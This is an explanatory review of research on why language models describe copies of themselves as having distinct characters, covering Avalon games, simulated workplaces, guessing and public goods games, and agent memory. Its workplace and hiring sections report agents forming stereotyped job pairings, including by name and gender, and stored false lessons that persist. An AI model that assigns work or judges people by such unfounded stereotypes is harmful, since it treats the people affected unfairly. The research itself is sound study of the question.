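# Why language models describe other model instances as having preferences and reasoning styles

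## What does it mean for a model to describe another instance?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often describe other AI systems as if each had its own character, even when the other system is a copy of the same model. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), five copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played 50 games of Avalon, a board game of hidden loyalties, under the names Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve. In the 23rd game, Eve preferred Alice and Bob to Alice and Diana for the first mission because the first pair "historically plays a bit more conservatively", even though Bob and Diana ran on the same model.

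Trait attribution means describing an agent by a lasting preference, style or disposition. Whether Eve's remark was true is a separate question from why the model produced it.

### Weights, instances and contexts

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers set its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a large body of mostly human writing. In post-training, developers adjust them further, using example conversations and scored answers, so that it behaves as a helpful assistant.

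An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. The context is all the text the instance receives as input, including instructions, the conversation so far and any stored memory. The system prompt is the instructions at the start of the context, usually from the company or person who deploys the model. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use the term "virtual instance" for the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Hardware is a poor way to tell instances apart, since a conversation may pass through servers in several states and a single chip may process many conversations at once.

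A persona is the character that a model's text expresses. Keeling and Street (2026) use "characters" to mean person-like things that at least appear to have stable behavioural and psychological dispositions. Post-training gives a model a default persona, the helpful assistant. Some developers also use character training, which the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes as post-training that builds traits, values and manner into the weights. A system prompt can modify or replace the default persona. A persona therefore comes partly from the weights, which all copies share, and partly from the context, which may differ between copies.

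### What can differ between two instances

A model's weights determine how likely it is to give each possible response in a given context. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so in the same context they are equally likely to give any particular response. Their answers can still differ because the software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, but such a difference isn't evidence that the copies differ in character.

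Any other difference between the instances has to come from the context, c. One instance may have different instructions, different memory notes or a longer conversation so far. It may also have tools that the other lacks, such as a search engine or a program for running code, and their results enter its context.

Chance can also create lasting differences between instances through their contexts. Suppose one of two identical instances happens to solve its first problem by contradiction. That solution is now in its context and may make it more likely to use the same method on the next problem. After an hour, the two could have quite different habits. But the difference would be entirely in the text, so a new instance given the same text would have the same habits.

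Different models also have different weights, so differences in character can persist across any number of new conversations, and researchers have measured them.

Language models usually treat an exact copy of themselves as a separate agent, but training can change this, and no fact about the copy determines whether they do. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five models that a second deployment existed elsewhere with the same weights, context, objective and preferences, and asked each model whether that deployment was itself. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. When Hao and Ho trained versions of the models on plain statements that "I" refers to the weights, the share of yes answers rose to 70%. It stayed at 0% for versions trained to identify with one running process.

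### Shared and distinguishing attributions

A shared attribution is a claim that another instance has a trait that all copies of the model have, such as "The other copy will want the exact figure." A distinguishing attribution is a claim that one instance differs in character from another, such as "Bob plays more conservatively than Diana." Distinguishing attributions need quite different evidence from shared ones.

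A model is often right when it says that another instance shares its preferences, because instances of the same model tend to make the same choices. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) gave models 110 choices between two options, such as a memorable rounded number for a headline or the exact number with its decimals. They scored how closely two sets of answers matched, with 1 meaning identical choice probabilities on every item. A fresh instance of the same model scored 0.979 against the original, while unrelated models scored about 0.89. So if an instance reliably picks the exact number, it can safely predict that a copy would too, at least if the copy has a similar system prompt.

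Two things limit how much that helps. Babu and colleagues dropped 90 of their 200 candidate items because too few screening models gave a stable answer when the two options swapped places, so models may have no settled preference to describe on many questions. Unrelated models are also already rather alike, at 0.89, so some of what a model gets right about its copy would be right about nearly any assistant.

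*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2025) gives an example of a distinguishing attribution that is wrong. In its simulated workplace, every agent in a run used the same model and prompt and had a number for a name. The program assigned jobs at random, and each agent had the same 0.8 chance of success at every job, whatever it wrote. The agents then discussed the results and assessed one another. Within a single run, they came to link particular agents with particular jobs, with association scores of 0.8 to 1.0. Across all runs, the scores were close to uniform, as one would expect if the pairings arose from chance events in each run.

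Chance alone can give identical agents different records. If every agent has a 0.8 chance of succeeding at each task, then over five tasks about a third will succeed every time and about a quarter will fail at least twice. A model can then truthfully report that Agent 3 has not failed yet, but it would be wrong to say that Agent 3 is suited to data science, because every agent has the same chance of succeeding at the next task.

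A claim that two agents with the same weights differ can still be true if their contexts differ in a way that changes behaviour. For example, an instance whose system prompt tells it to check each step twice may well be more careful than one without that instruction. Babu and colleagues found that a policy of about 150 words in the prompt could shift a model's choices a long way towards the preferences in the policy.

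Eve's remark about Bob falls somewhere in between. The players carried notes from game to game, so their contexts differed. The word "cautious" appeared 23 to 26 times in those notes for each of Alice, Bob, Charlie and Eve, so it seems to describe how GPT-5.1 plays more than it distinguishes those four. It appeared at most 16 times for Diana. That fits Eve's preference for Bob, but it cannot show that Bob was more cautious, since the notes and the remark come from the same observers. Ellawela's prompt also asked for an observation about each player's "playstyle or patterns", so the players did not come up with the idea of describing styles on their own.

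### Measuring a preference or a reasoning style

Checking a description requires a measure of the trait that does not rely on anyone's description. For a preference, the usual measure is repeated choice. Babu and colleagues gave a model the same two options many times, in both orders, and recorded the share p of times it chose a given one. The quantity 2|p − 0.5| then runs from 0, where the model chooses each option equally often, to 1, where it always chooses the same one. Both orders are needed because a model may prefer a position in the list rather than an option, as one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did. It answered in the required format but reversed its choice with the order of the options 78% of the time.

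Even a good measure can show differences between two instances of the same model. When two providers served the identical version of one model, its majority answers agreed at a rate of 0.925. Sampling noise and differences in how each provider runs the model may both contribute to the gap. Small differences between two instances are therefore weak evidence that they have different preferences or reasoning styles.

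Reasoning style shows in the steps and wording that recur across solutions. The RLHF Book separates the word sequences a model repeats from how those sequences link together, and researchers can count both. To test the claim that an instance "prefers careful proofs", a researcher could give it and a second instance the same fifty problems and count how often each tries a small case first or verifies the result at the end. Each instance would need several runs, because two batches of solutions from the same instance will also differ.

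Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turn this approach into a general definition. They take a behaviourist view, defining a trait by what the model does and leaving its internal states aside. The trait is the score that a function, called a trait measure, returns for a set of context–response pairs, such as the percentage of questions the model answered truthfully. A model shows the trait consistently to the extent that its scores on repeated samples stay close to that score, as measured by the mean squared deviation.

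On this definition, a model has a trait only over some range of inputs, so calling it "truthful" without specifying the inputs is incomplete. Ward and colleagues also ask whether a trait holds steady over an interaction (stationary) or comes to mirror the behaviour already in the context (reflective). They tested this by filling the context with answers of varying quality and measuring the answers that followed. GPT-4's harmfulness stayed roughly the same whatever came before, but after long runs of untruthful answers, its new answers tended to be untruthful too. Two agents with the same weights but different histories could therefore differ in their reflective traits, but should share their stationary ones. Most of these tests were multiple-choice, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge, so they are weak evidence of how a model behaves over a long piece of work.

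### Anthropomorphism and the intentional stance

Describing a model instance as having preferences or a reasoning style could mistake software for a person. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, define anthropomorphism as the tendency to credit nonhuman agents with humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions. They propose that people do this more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand and deal effectively with an agent, and when they lack social contact. The theory is about people, but the first two factors have rough counterparts in a language model, which learned from human writing and often has to predict other agents, while lack of social contact has no obvious counterpart.

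How readily people attribute mental capacities to language models depends partly on how the models are presented. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 470 participants watch either no video or a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models than the other groups did, although the models were the same in every case.

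None of this makes a trait description false. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one reasons from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, as people do when they rely on an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People take this stance toward chess computers, and Dennett extends it to apple trees. Where spring storms come late, he advises planting varieties that are "particularly cautious about concluding that it is spring".

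Dennett uses the example of a lectern to explain why the intentional stance doesn't justify attributing beliefs to just anything. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but everyone knew that already. For Dennett, people are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds at prediction is an objective fact.

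The same test applies to trait attribution. "This copy is cautious" passes if it predicts the copy's behaviour better than knowing only which model it runs on and what is in its context. Guo and Xu's job pairings fail because they add nothing to the fixed 0.8. A shared attribution can pass easily when the listener does not know the model.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reach a similar position from the debate over whether language models have minds. They hold that ordinary practice gives a defeasible reason to ascribe undemanding states, such as beliefs and desires, but that ascribing consciousness calls for much more caution. A disposition to check one's work is, if anything, less demanding than a belief. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, grant that human terms are often useful but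 argue that researchers rely on them too heavily. One alternative they recommend is to treat a model's outputs as simulations that need not reflect internal states. That is a good reason to be careful about which internal states we infer from a trait, but it does not undermine a score that measures only behaviour.

### Three candidate explanations

The habit of describing other instances as having preferences and reasoning styles might come from human writing. Pretraining text describes people, fictional characters and chatbots by their traits, and a model asked about another agent may simply do the same.

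A model might describe another instance as having preferences and a reasoning style because it is playing a role. Post-training and prompts cast the model as an assistant, a teammate or a player in a game, and a person in that role would naturally comment on the others' styles.

When a model describes another instance, it may be using a general method for predicting agents. A short summary of an agent's lasting tendencies helps predict what it will do next, and a model may form such summaries for anything that behaves like an agent, including copies of itself.

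## Do models give different characters to identical agents?

Copies of one model came to describe one another as different in both Guo and Xu's simulated workplace and Ellawela's Avalon tournament. Neither study measured how far those descriptions went beyond what luck and the experimenters' questions would have produced.

### Stereotypes in a simulated workplace

In each round of a workplace run, the program announced everyone's results, and the agents then wrote to one another in pairs, in small groups or as a whole company. They received these messages with the next round's announcements. At the end of the stage, another model used the agents' assessments of one another to list the jobs that suit each agent and the agents that suit each job.

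Some runs had a second stage, in which a "boss" agent read the full history and assigned the jobs itself. The chance of success stayed at 0.8 for every agent at every job, so no assignment had better odds than any other.

Guo and Xu sorted the jobs into four categories, using two dimensions on which psychologists often place stereotypes: warmth, or how well-meaning someone seems, and competence. Data scientist counted as warm and competent, manager as cold and competent, rehabilitation counsellor as warm and incompetent, and janitor as cold and incompetent. They then calculated four indices:

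- The role stereotyping index is (Cmax / Ctotal) × ln N, where Ctotal is the total score across N categories and Cmax is the score of the highest one. It rises as associations pile up in a single category.
- The group bias coefficient is AR × (1 − NE). AR is the share of evaluations that agree, and NE is the normalised entropy of the ratings, a measure of how widely they spread.
- The competence attribution index is |H − L| / R, where H and L are the mean ratings for high-competence and low-competence jobs and R is the largest possible difference.
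- The stereotype intensity index is √(W² + C²) / (2√2), where W and C are normalised warmth and competence scores.

| Index | Mean over all runs | Random jobs | Boss assigns jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role stereotyping | 0.79 | about 0.7 | about 0.9 |
| Group bias | 0.55 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Competence attribution | 0.22 | 0.16–0.22 | 0.24–0.26 |
| Stereotype intensity | 0.41 | generally lower | generally higher |

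The boss's effect on the role index grew with the number of rounds and peaked at 1.1 around round 16. Part of this is to be expected from any boss that tends to give the same agent the same kind of work. If it keeps assigning data science to Agent 3, then Agent 3 really does have a longer record as a data scientist than the other agents.

Guo and Xu repeated the runs with profiles in place of numbers, giving each agent a name, an age, a gender and a physical description. This time the associations remained after averaging over all the runs, with scores from 0.06 to 0.52. Andrew He, a 28-year-old man with glasses, scored 0.52 for data scientist, while Esperanza Morales, a 32-year-old woman with long dark hair, scored 0.06 for janitor. Neither profile included qualifications or experience.

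The numbered agents' pairings had averaged out, so the models had stereotypes about kinds of people but not about numbered agents. That rules out stereotypes as a source of the numbered agents' pairings, but it does not show that those pairings were stronger than chance would produce.

### What chance alone would produce

The role index cannot reach zero because, with four categories, ln N is 1.386 and even a perfectly even spread of associations scores 0.25 × 1.386, or 0.35. Associations that all fall in one category score 1.386. The reported mean of 0.79 means the top category held about 57% of the total score, which sounds well above the 25% expected from an even split.

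But random data are rarely spread evenly, especially in small samples. If ten associations each land in one of the four categories at random, the top category holds 42% of them on average, which gives an index of 0.58. With five associations it holds 50%, for an index of 0.69, and with three it holds 56%, for an index of 0.78. So 0.79 could be strong evidence of stereotyping or almost none, depending on how many associations went into each score. Guo and Xu could have settled this by shuffling the associations at random and recalculating the index, but they report no such comparison.

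The other indices can also mislead. The competence index uses an absolute difference, so noise in either direction raises it. The intensity index measures distance from a neutral point, so a group of agents who rated every colleague as equally warm and equally competent would score highly if the ratings were very positive, even though they didn't distinguish between colleagues. Universal praise would also push the group bias coefficient towards 1, because the ratings would hardly vary. Many runs did score between 0.9 and 1.0 on that coefficient, which Guo and Xu interpret as stereotypes becoming consensus. The scores could equally mean the agents agreed that they were all good at their jobs.

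Chance also produced differences between the agents that they could talk about. With an 80% chance of success on each task, an agent has a 0.8¹⁰ chance of completing all ten, or 11%. The chance that at least one of five agents does so is 1 − (1 − 0.107)⁵, or 43%. On average, the best and worst of the five finish nearly three successes apart. After ten rounds, a typical office therefore has one agent that looks strong and another that looks weak. An observer who updated by Bayes' rule from a reasonable prior would treat ten tasks as weak evidence of ability.

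Random assignment also makes agents look specialised. If an agent is randomly assigned ten jobs, with each of the four categories equally likely, its most common category supplies 4.2 of them on average. So even if agents only reported who had done what, their reports would pair some agents with some categories more often than others.

A closely related experiment has the missing baseline. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models acted as hiring consultants for a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, the model filled one job with an applicant from one of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and immediately learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 0.9 chance of success at every job.

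Wu and colleagues measured how concentrated each group was in particular kinds of job, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over four kinds) to 2 (confined to one). Random hiring scored 0.25, human participants scored 0.84 and the leading models of the time averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. The same group landed in different jobs from run to run, as expected if early luck set the pattern. Newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors did.

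The proposed cause is too little exploration. After a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, the model hires another Tufa as a doctor, so it gets no evidence that a Weki would have done just as well. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) had already described how people can form false beliefs about groups in this way.

This is good support for the boss result, since a boss agent faces much the same task, but weaker support for the claim that agents misdescribe their peers when jobs are random. Repeatedly hiring Tufa doctors may not reflect any belief about the Tufa, because when all applicants are equally good, repeating a successful choice works as well as any other. When Wu and colleagues offered a bonus for variety, nearly all the models fell below the random baseline, so a different incentive easily overrode whatever the models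 had learned about the groups.

### A model as the judge

In the workplace study, stereotypes appeared in 99% to 100% of runs for every family of models, and strong stereotypes in 90% to 97%. To produce these rates, one model read the logs and wrote a report on how stereotypes had developed, and a second model extracted a verdict from the report. The two models also identified a halo effect, in which one good trait influences the whole assessment, in 94% to 98% of runs.

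A rate near 100% means little unless we know how often the judge finds stereotypes where there are none. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how a judge's errors change the rate it reports. Let θ be the true rate, q₁ the chance that the judge recognises a real case and q₀ the chance that it correctly rejects a false one. On average, the judge reports a rate of (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀). A judge that accepts everything has q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0, so it reports 100% regardless of the true rate.

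Real judges can come close to that. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues asked 14 models to check feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge that caught only 25% of false claims would report stereotypes in 75% of runs even if no run contained any. Checking code feedback is a different task, so the figures do not carry over directly, but Guo and Xu's instructions also pushed their judge in the same direction by asking it to report on stereotype development.

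The judge's verdicts also don't reflect the study's main effect. For GPT models, the four indices were generally higher with a boss, but the judge found stereotypes in 100% of runs both with and without one, so its rate had no room to increase. Running the judge on a few dozen logs in which people had found no stereotypes would have given an estimate of q₀, and Lee and colleagues' formula could then have corrected the rate.

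### Five reputations in Avalon

Ellawela's tournament gives better evidence of distinct characters, since the descriptions stayed with the same five names for 50 games. In five-player Avalon, three good players try to win by completing three missions, which two evil players can secretly sabotage. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil but must hide it, because the evil side can still win at the end by identifying Merlin.

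After each game, the program revealed everyone's role. Each player then wrote a note about each of the other four, and these notes accumulated in its memory. Ellawela counted how often 15 chosen words appeared in the notes. Counts by role are available for three of the players.

| Player | "Subtle" | When evil / good | "Straightforward" | When evil / good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 9 | 3 / 6 | 29 | 1 / 28 |
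| Bob | 28 | 16 / 12 | 27 | 0 / 27 |
| Charlie | 38 | – | 25 | – |
| Diana | 35 | – | 25 | – |
| Eve | 25 | 16 / 9 | 17 | 1 / 16 |

Much of this vocabulary describes players' roles. Players wrote the notes after learning who had been evil, and they almost never called an evil player straightforward. Some of the words also came from the game's prompt, where Merlin's instructions were to "subtly guide the team" and evil players' instructions were to create confusion "while appearing trustworthy". Each game had one Merlin and two evil players, so any given player had a role that called for concealment 60% of the time.

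The counts for "subtle" still differ between players. If the word were equally likely to be applied to each of the five, each would have about 27 of the 135 mentions. A chi-squared test, which checks whether counts are more uneven than chance allows, gives 19.0 on 4 degrees of freedom. If the labels were independent, a value that high would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

Nearly all of that comes from Alice. Without her, the statistic falls to 3.5 on 3 degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a larger value about one time in three. The gap between Charlie's 38 and Diana's 35 is far too small to mean anything, though Ellawela singles out the 38 as a consistent reputation. At most, the word separates Alice from the other four players.

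Even the evidence for Alice is weaker than the test suggests, because the labels are not independent. Four copies of one model watched the same game, learned the same roles and then described the same player. If the copies tended to choose the word in pairs, the effective number of labels would halve and the probability would rise from under 0.001 to about 0.05. If all four always agreed, the probability would be about 0.3.

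Alice probably wasn't called "subtle" less often just because she drew fewer evil roles. With random roles, a player should be evil in about 20 of the 50 games, give or take three or four. Bob and Eve were each called "subtle" 16 times when evil, and Alice 3 times. Roles alone could explain that gap only if Alice had been evil in about four games, which random draws would almost never produce. Feedback from earlier notes is a likelier cause, since the other players may already have had several notes calling her straightforward by the time she played evil. The name "Alice" or her place in the turn order might also have mattered, since both stayed fixed, and only shuffling the names would rule that out.

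### Who gets chosen for the team

The players with the best reputations also went on more missions than those with the worst. After 20 games, Ellawela counted the positive words in the notes about each player: 76 for Alice, 63 for Diana, 49 for Charlie, 42 for Bob and 29 for Eve. Over the next 30 games, Alice and Diana got 150 places on approved missions, 46% more than the 103 that Bob and Eve got. The difference was still 38% after Ellawela removed the cases where leaders had chosen themselves.

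This is the strongest sign in either study that the descriptions affected decisions, but a high score partly reflects how often a player drew a good role in the first 20 games. "Straightforward" was among the positive words, and players were described that way almost only when they were good. The program drew roles afresh for each game, so earlier roles could not help predict who would be good in game 21. If the leaders favoured Alice because she had so often turned out to be good, they were wrongly treating her past roles as evidence about her next one.

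At least one player noticed the problem. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had become evil.

The design cannot show that the notes caused the choices. There was only one tournament, with one set of reputations, so another difference between Alice and Diana and the other players, such as turn order, could have produced the same result. Ellawela also ran 60 games without memory but compared them on how often the evil side won. If players named Alice and Diana also got extra places in those games, the notes cannot be the whole explanation.

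### Asking for a character

Both experiments counted descriptions that they had required the models to write. An Avalon player that thought the other four players were alike had no natural way to say so except to write the same sentence four times.

The agents' unprompted remarks are more informative. Ellawela found 105 references to earlier games in the Avalon discussions, where the prompt asked only for a comment on whom to trust or send on the mission. Each game has at least three rounds of discussion with five messages each, so 50 games contain at least 750 messages, and no more than about one in seven referred to an earlier game. Some of those references were about a past mistake rather than anyone's character. So models do bring up one another's habits unprompted, but much less often than the notes alone would suggest.

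Leading prompts are common in this kind of research. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 experiments with simulated societies, using six models to look for instructions that steer agents towards the expected result. The models flagged about half of the prompts. Among the hidden-role games with enough information to assess, only 13% passed. These rates are rough because the models agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

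The audit's reproductions are firmer evidence. In one study of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Removing that line cut the share of agents who believed the story from 56% to 33%. The workplace and Avalon prompts were much less direct, but a prompt that requires a description of every player could also inflate the number of trait claims.

### How a stored label outlasts the luck behind it

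A label that starts by chance can persist because agents write it down and read it again. Suppose Alice happens to be on the good side in her first two games, and the others note that she is straightforward. Those notes are in their contexts for game three, so an ambiguous vote from Alice looks honest to them, and the word "straightforward" is there to reuse. The next note repeats it, and after ten games the record appears to contain ten separate observations.

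Labels can also cut off the evidence that would correct them. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a software service always fails with a certain setting, avoids that setting from then on, and never discovers the error. Similarly, a workplace boss who decides that Agent 4 is no data scientist stops giving it data science jobs and never sees that it can do them. Random assignment avoids this problem because Agent 4 keeps getting data science jobs and keeps succeeding at 80% of them.

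Contrary evidence may not be enough, though. *Honest Lying* (2026) examined agents that write a reflection after each failure and read it before the next attempt. On 16 household tasks from the text game ALFWorld where the agent was stuck, it wrote 121 reflections, none of which mentioned the correct object. Without the memory, the agent could solve some of the tasks it had failed with the memory. Errors also spread from one task to another. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), a driving agent whose starting memory contained noisy records got rapidly worse within 500 runs.

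These agents recorded mistakes about tasks. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) isolated the effect of chance, using tools instead of colleagues. A model read about an earlier run in which an agent had sensibly picked the more reliable of two tools, but the tool had failed by bad luck. The model then wrote a lesson for future runs. A fresh instance received the lesson and the full log, which recorded at least 180 runs of each tool, and chose a tool for the next run.

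The fresh instances picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson from the unlucky failure, and 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant note instead, although both groups had the same log and knew about the same failure. The effect was clear in six of the eleven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, but small or absent in the three Claude models and two GPT-6 models. A repeat of the Avalon tournament with current models could therefore produce different results.

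A lasting record can reflect a real difference between agents rather than luck, as one did in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026). The study gave six agents with the same weights one passage each and a series of questions to answer. Two of the agents always held the useful passages, and this difference in context alone made them better to consult. An algorithm that kept its consultation statistics from an earlier block of questions sent agents to useful peers 4 to 5 percentage points more often than one that started without them. Answers did not measurably improve.

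A false description of an agent's style can become accurate because other agents repeat it. If the workplace agents keep telling Agent 3 that it is the careful one, those messages are in its context and may well make it more careful. Its chance of success would still be 0.8, because the program fixed that number.

The survey mentions one remedy, which is to make an agent cite specific episodes for each general claim it stores. That would stop invented claims, but it does little against claims based on bad luck, because the episodes are real. In the workplace, about a third of agents would fail at least three of their first ten tasks, and a colleague could cite those failures as proof that such an agent is unreliable. Telling the agents how chance works may help more. The unlucky lesson had an effect of 4 percentage points when Nakayashiki's log included a statement that failures were independent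 one-off events, compared with 18 points when it didn't.

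## Do models act differently depending on who they think the other agent is?

The Avalon leaders favoured players with good reputations, but those players also had fixed names, turns and histories. A cleaner test keeps the task the same and changes only the description of the other agent. If a model then acts differently, the description must have caused the change.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

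*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested this with a guessing game. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins.

If the other players pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is two thirds of 50, or 33. A player who expects everyone else to work this out should guess two thirds of 33, or 22. The next steps give 15 and 10, and the guesses keep shrinking towards 0. Everyone guessing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can do better by changing only their own guess.

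But 0 is a good guess only if the other players also reason their way to 0. If they average 33, a guess of 22 beats a guess of 0. A player's guess therefore depends on how many steps of reasoning it expects the others to take.

Kim gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three prompts differed only in whether they described the opponents as "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times, for 4,200 trials in total.

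Across 21 of the models, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Twelve of these had a median of 0 against both kinds. The other nine guessed lower against AIs than against humans, but did not reach 0 against both kinds. Claude Opus 4, for instance, had a median of 19 against humans, 8.25 against other AIs and 3.25 against AIs like itself. Some older models made no distinction, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose median was 50 against everyone.

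Kim concludes that the 21 models rank themselves as more rational than other AIs, and other AIs as more rational than humans. The evidence for the gap between humans and AIs is strong, since the models' medians differed by 15.6 points on average. The gap between other AIs and "AI models like you" averaged only 1.15 points, though Kim acknowledges that the twelve models already at 0 could not lower their medians further.

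The 21 models also agree partly because Kim included only models that showed roughly the expected order. Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly distinguished humans from AIs, with medians of 16 and 10, but Kim excluded it because its median rose to 10.5 against AIs like itself. Even so, of all 28 models, 23 had a lower mean guess for "AI models like you" than for "other AI models", four had a higher one and one had equal means, so the small difference is probably real.

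Guessing lower against "AI models like you" than against "other AI models" doesn't necessarily mean that the models consider themselves the most rational. "Other AI models" could include anything from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, while a strong model can infer that "AI models like you" are strong. It could guess lower for that reason and still think that many other AIs were its equals.

The guesses against humans were sensible, since people in these experiments usually stop after one or two steps. The guesses against AIs were often too low. The 28 models' average guess against other AIs was 8.6, so the winning number in a game between them would have been about 5.8.

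People also overestimate AI players in this game. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants played a three-player version against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both of which guessed 50. The mistake didn't hurt the participants, because any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50.

### Would "game theorists" have had the same effect?

Kim did not try describing the opponents as game theorists. That label would probably have lowered the guesses too, because advanced game theorists' guesses move towards 0, as Kim notes, while most people's do not.

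If models also guessed 0 against game theorists, the main effect in Kim's study could be an assumption about skill. Kim describes the effect as a form of self-awareness, but the models would only need to associate "AI" with being good at games. If they still guessed near 20 against game theorists, something more specific to AI would have to be involved.

Knowing the name of the other agent's model can also help predict what it will do. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. The developer was the best predictor of how often a model cooperated, but this information goes out of date quickly,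 since cooperation fell 33-fold across generations of OpenAI's models and rose sevenfold across Google's.

### Playing against oneself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested what happens when a model thinks it is playing against itself. They used a public goods game, in which players choose how much to put into a shared pool. In the two-player version, each player receives 10 points per round and contributes C of them. If the two contributions add up to T, each player earns:

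(10 − C) + 1.6T/2

Each point a player contributes therefore gives each player 0.8 points. If both contribute everything, they earn 16 each, and if neither contributes, they earn 10 each. But if one keeps everything while the other contributes everything, the one who keeps earns 18 and the other earns 8. Each game lasted 20 rounds.

Each model's prompt described the other player either as "another AI agent" or as a model with the same name as its own. The second description was false in the first two studies, where GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. Each model also had instructions to prioritise the common good ("collective"), to prioritise its own score ("selfish") or simply to follow the rules ("neutral"). The pairs played 100 games for every combination of instructions under each description.

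The table shows the change in average contribution per round, in points, when the prompt said the other player was the model itself. The ranges cover the three possible instructions to the other player. In the third study, four real copies of one model played together, all with the same instructions.

| Model and instructions | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 (real copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, collective | −2.3 to −2.0 | −1.0 to −0.3 | no clear change |
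| GPT-4o, selfish | +1.2 to +3.0 | −0.9 to +0.1 | no clear change |
| Claude Sonnet 4, collective | −0.5 to +0.3 | −1.3 to −0.3 | more |
| Claude Sonnet 4, selfish | +3.0 to +3.9 | −0.3 to +0.5 | no clear change |
| Llama 4, collective | −1.1 to +2.6 | +0.3 to +0.5 | more |
| Llama 4, selfish | −1.8 to +2.0 | −0.5 to −0.3 | less |
| Qwen3, collective | −3.4 to −2.3 | −0.5 to −0.1 | more in early rounds |
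| Qwen3, selfish | +2.6 to +4.2 | −0.6 to +0.2 | more |

In Study 1, the effect of telling models they were playing a copy of themselves depended on their other instructions. Models instructed to be selfish, other than Llama 4, gave more when told this, while GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave less when instructed to act collectively. When both players had neutral instructions, it changed contributions by about half a point or less.

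For Study 2, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning, and no longer repeated the rules and the other player's name every round. The large increases among selfish models disappeared. The repetition may have caused part of the original effect, since Sonnet 4's responses had sometimes mentioned it, but only when the opponent supposedly shared its name. In one game, a response referred to the "SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and the opponent's name.

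In Study 3, the models really were playing copies of themselves, and the direction of the effect changed again. Collective Sonnet 4 had given slightly less to a supposed copy in Study 2, but it gave as much as 2.5 points more to three real copies in Study 3. The wording could explain some of this, because the prompts in both studies described a game "against" another AI but "with" a named model, which may have sounded friendlier. Friendlier wording cannot explain the Study 2 results, where GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 mostly gave less in the named version.

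Naming the model can change its behaviour, but these results don't fit a settled belief about its copies. If Sonnet 4 thought that Sonnet 4 was generous, or untrustworthy, the label should have shifted its contributions in a more consistent direction. Long and Teplica are unsure of the cause. The models rarely commented on playing against themselves, though some mentioned that both players had similar reasoning abilities.

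### Which models get help

Labels also affect how models treat one another in more realistic work. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in seven environments:

- A manager can comfort a subagent that has received abusive comments on its code.
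- A coworker can give up places in a computing queue so that another agent can start its jobs.
- A peer can encourage or help an agent that is struggling with a proof.
- A researcher builds an experiment that might be bad for the AI model it studies.
- A monitor can intervene when one agent is using harsh language towards another.
- Two further coworker environments involve software testing and buying resources.

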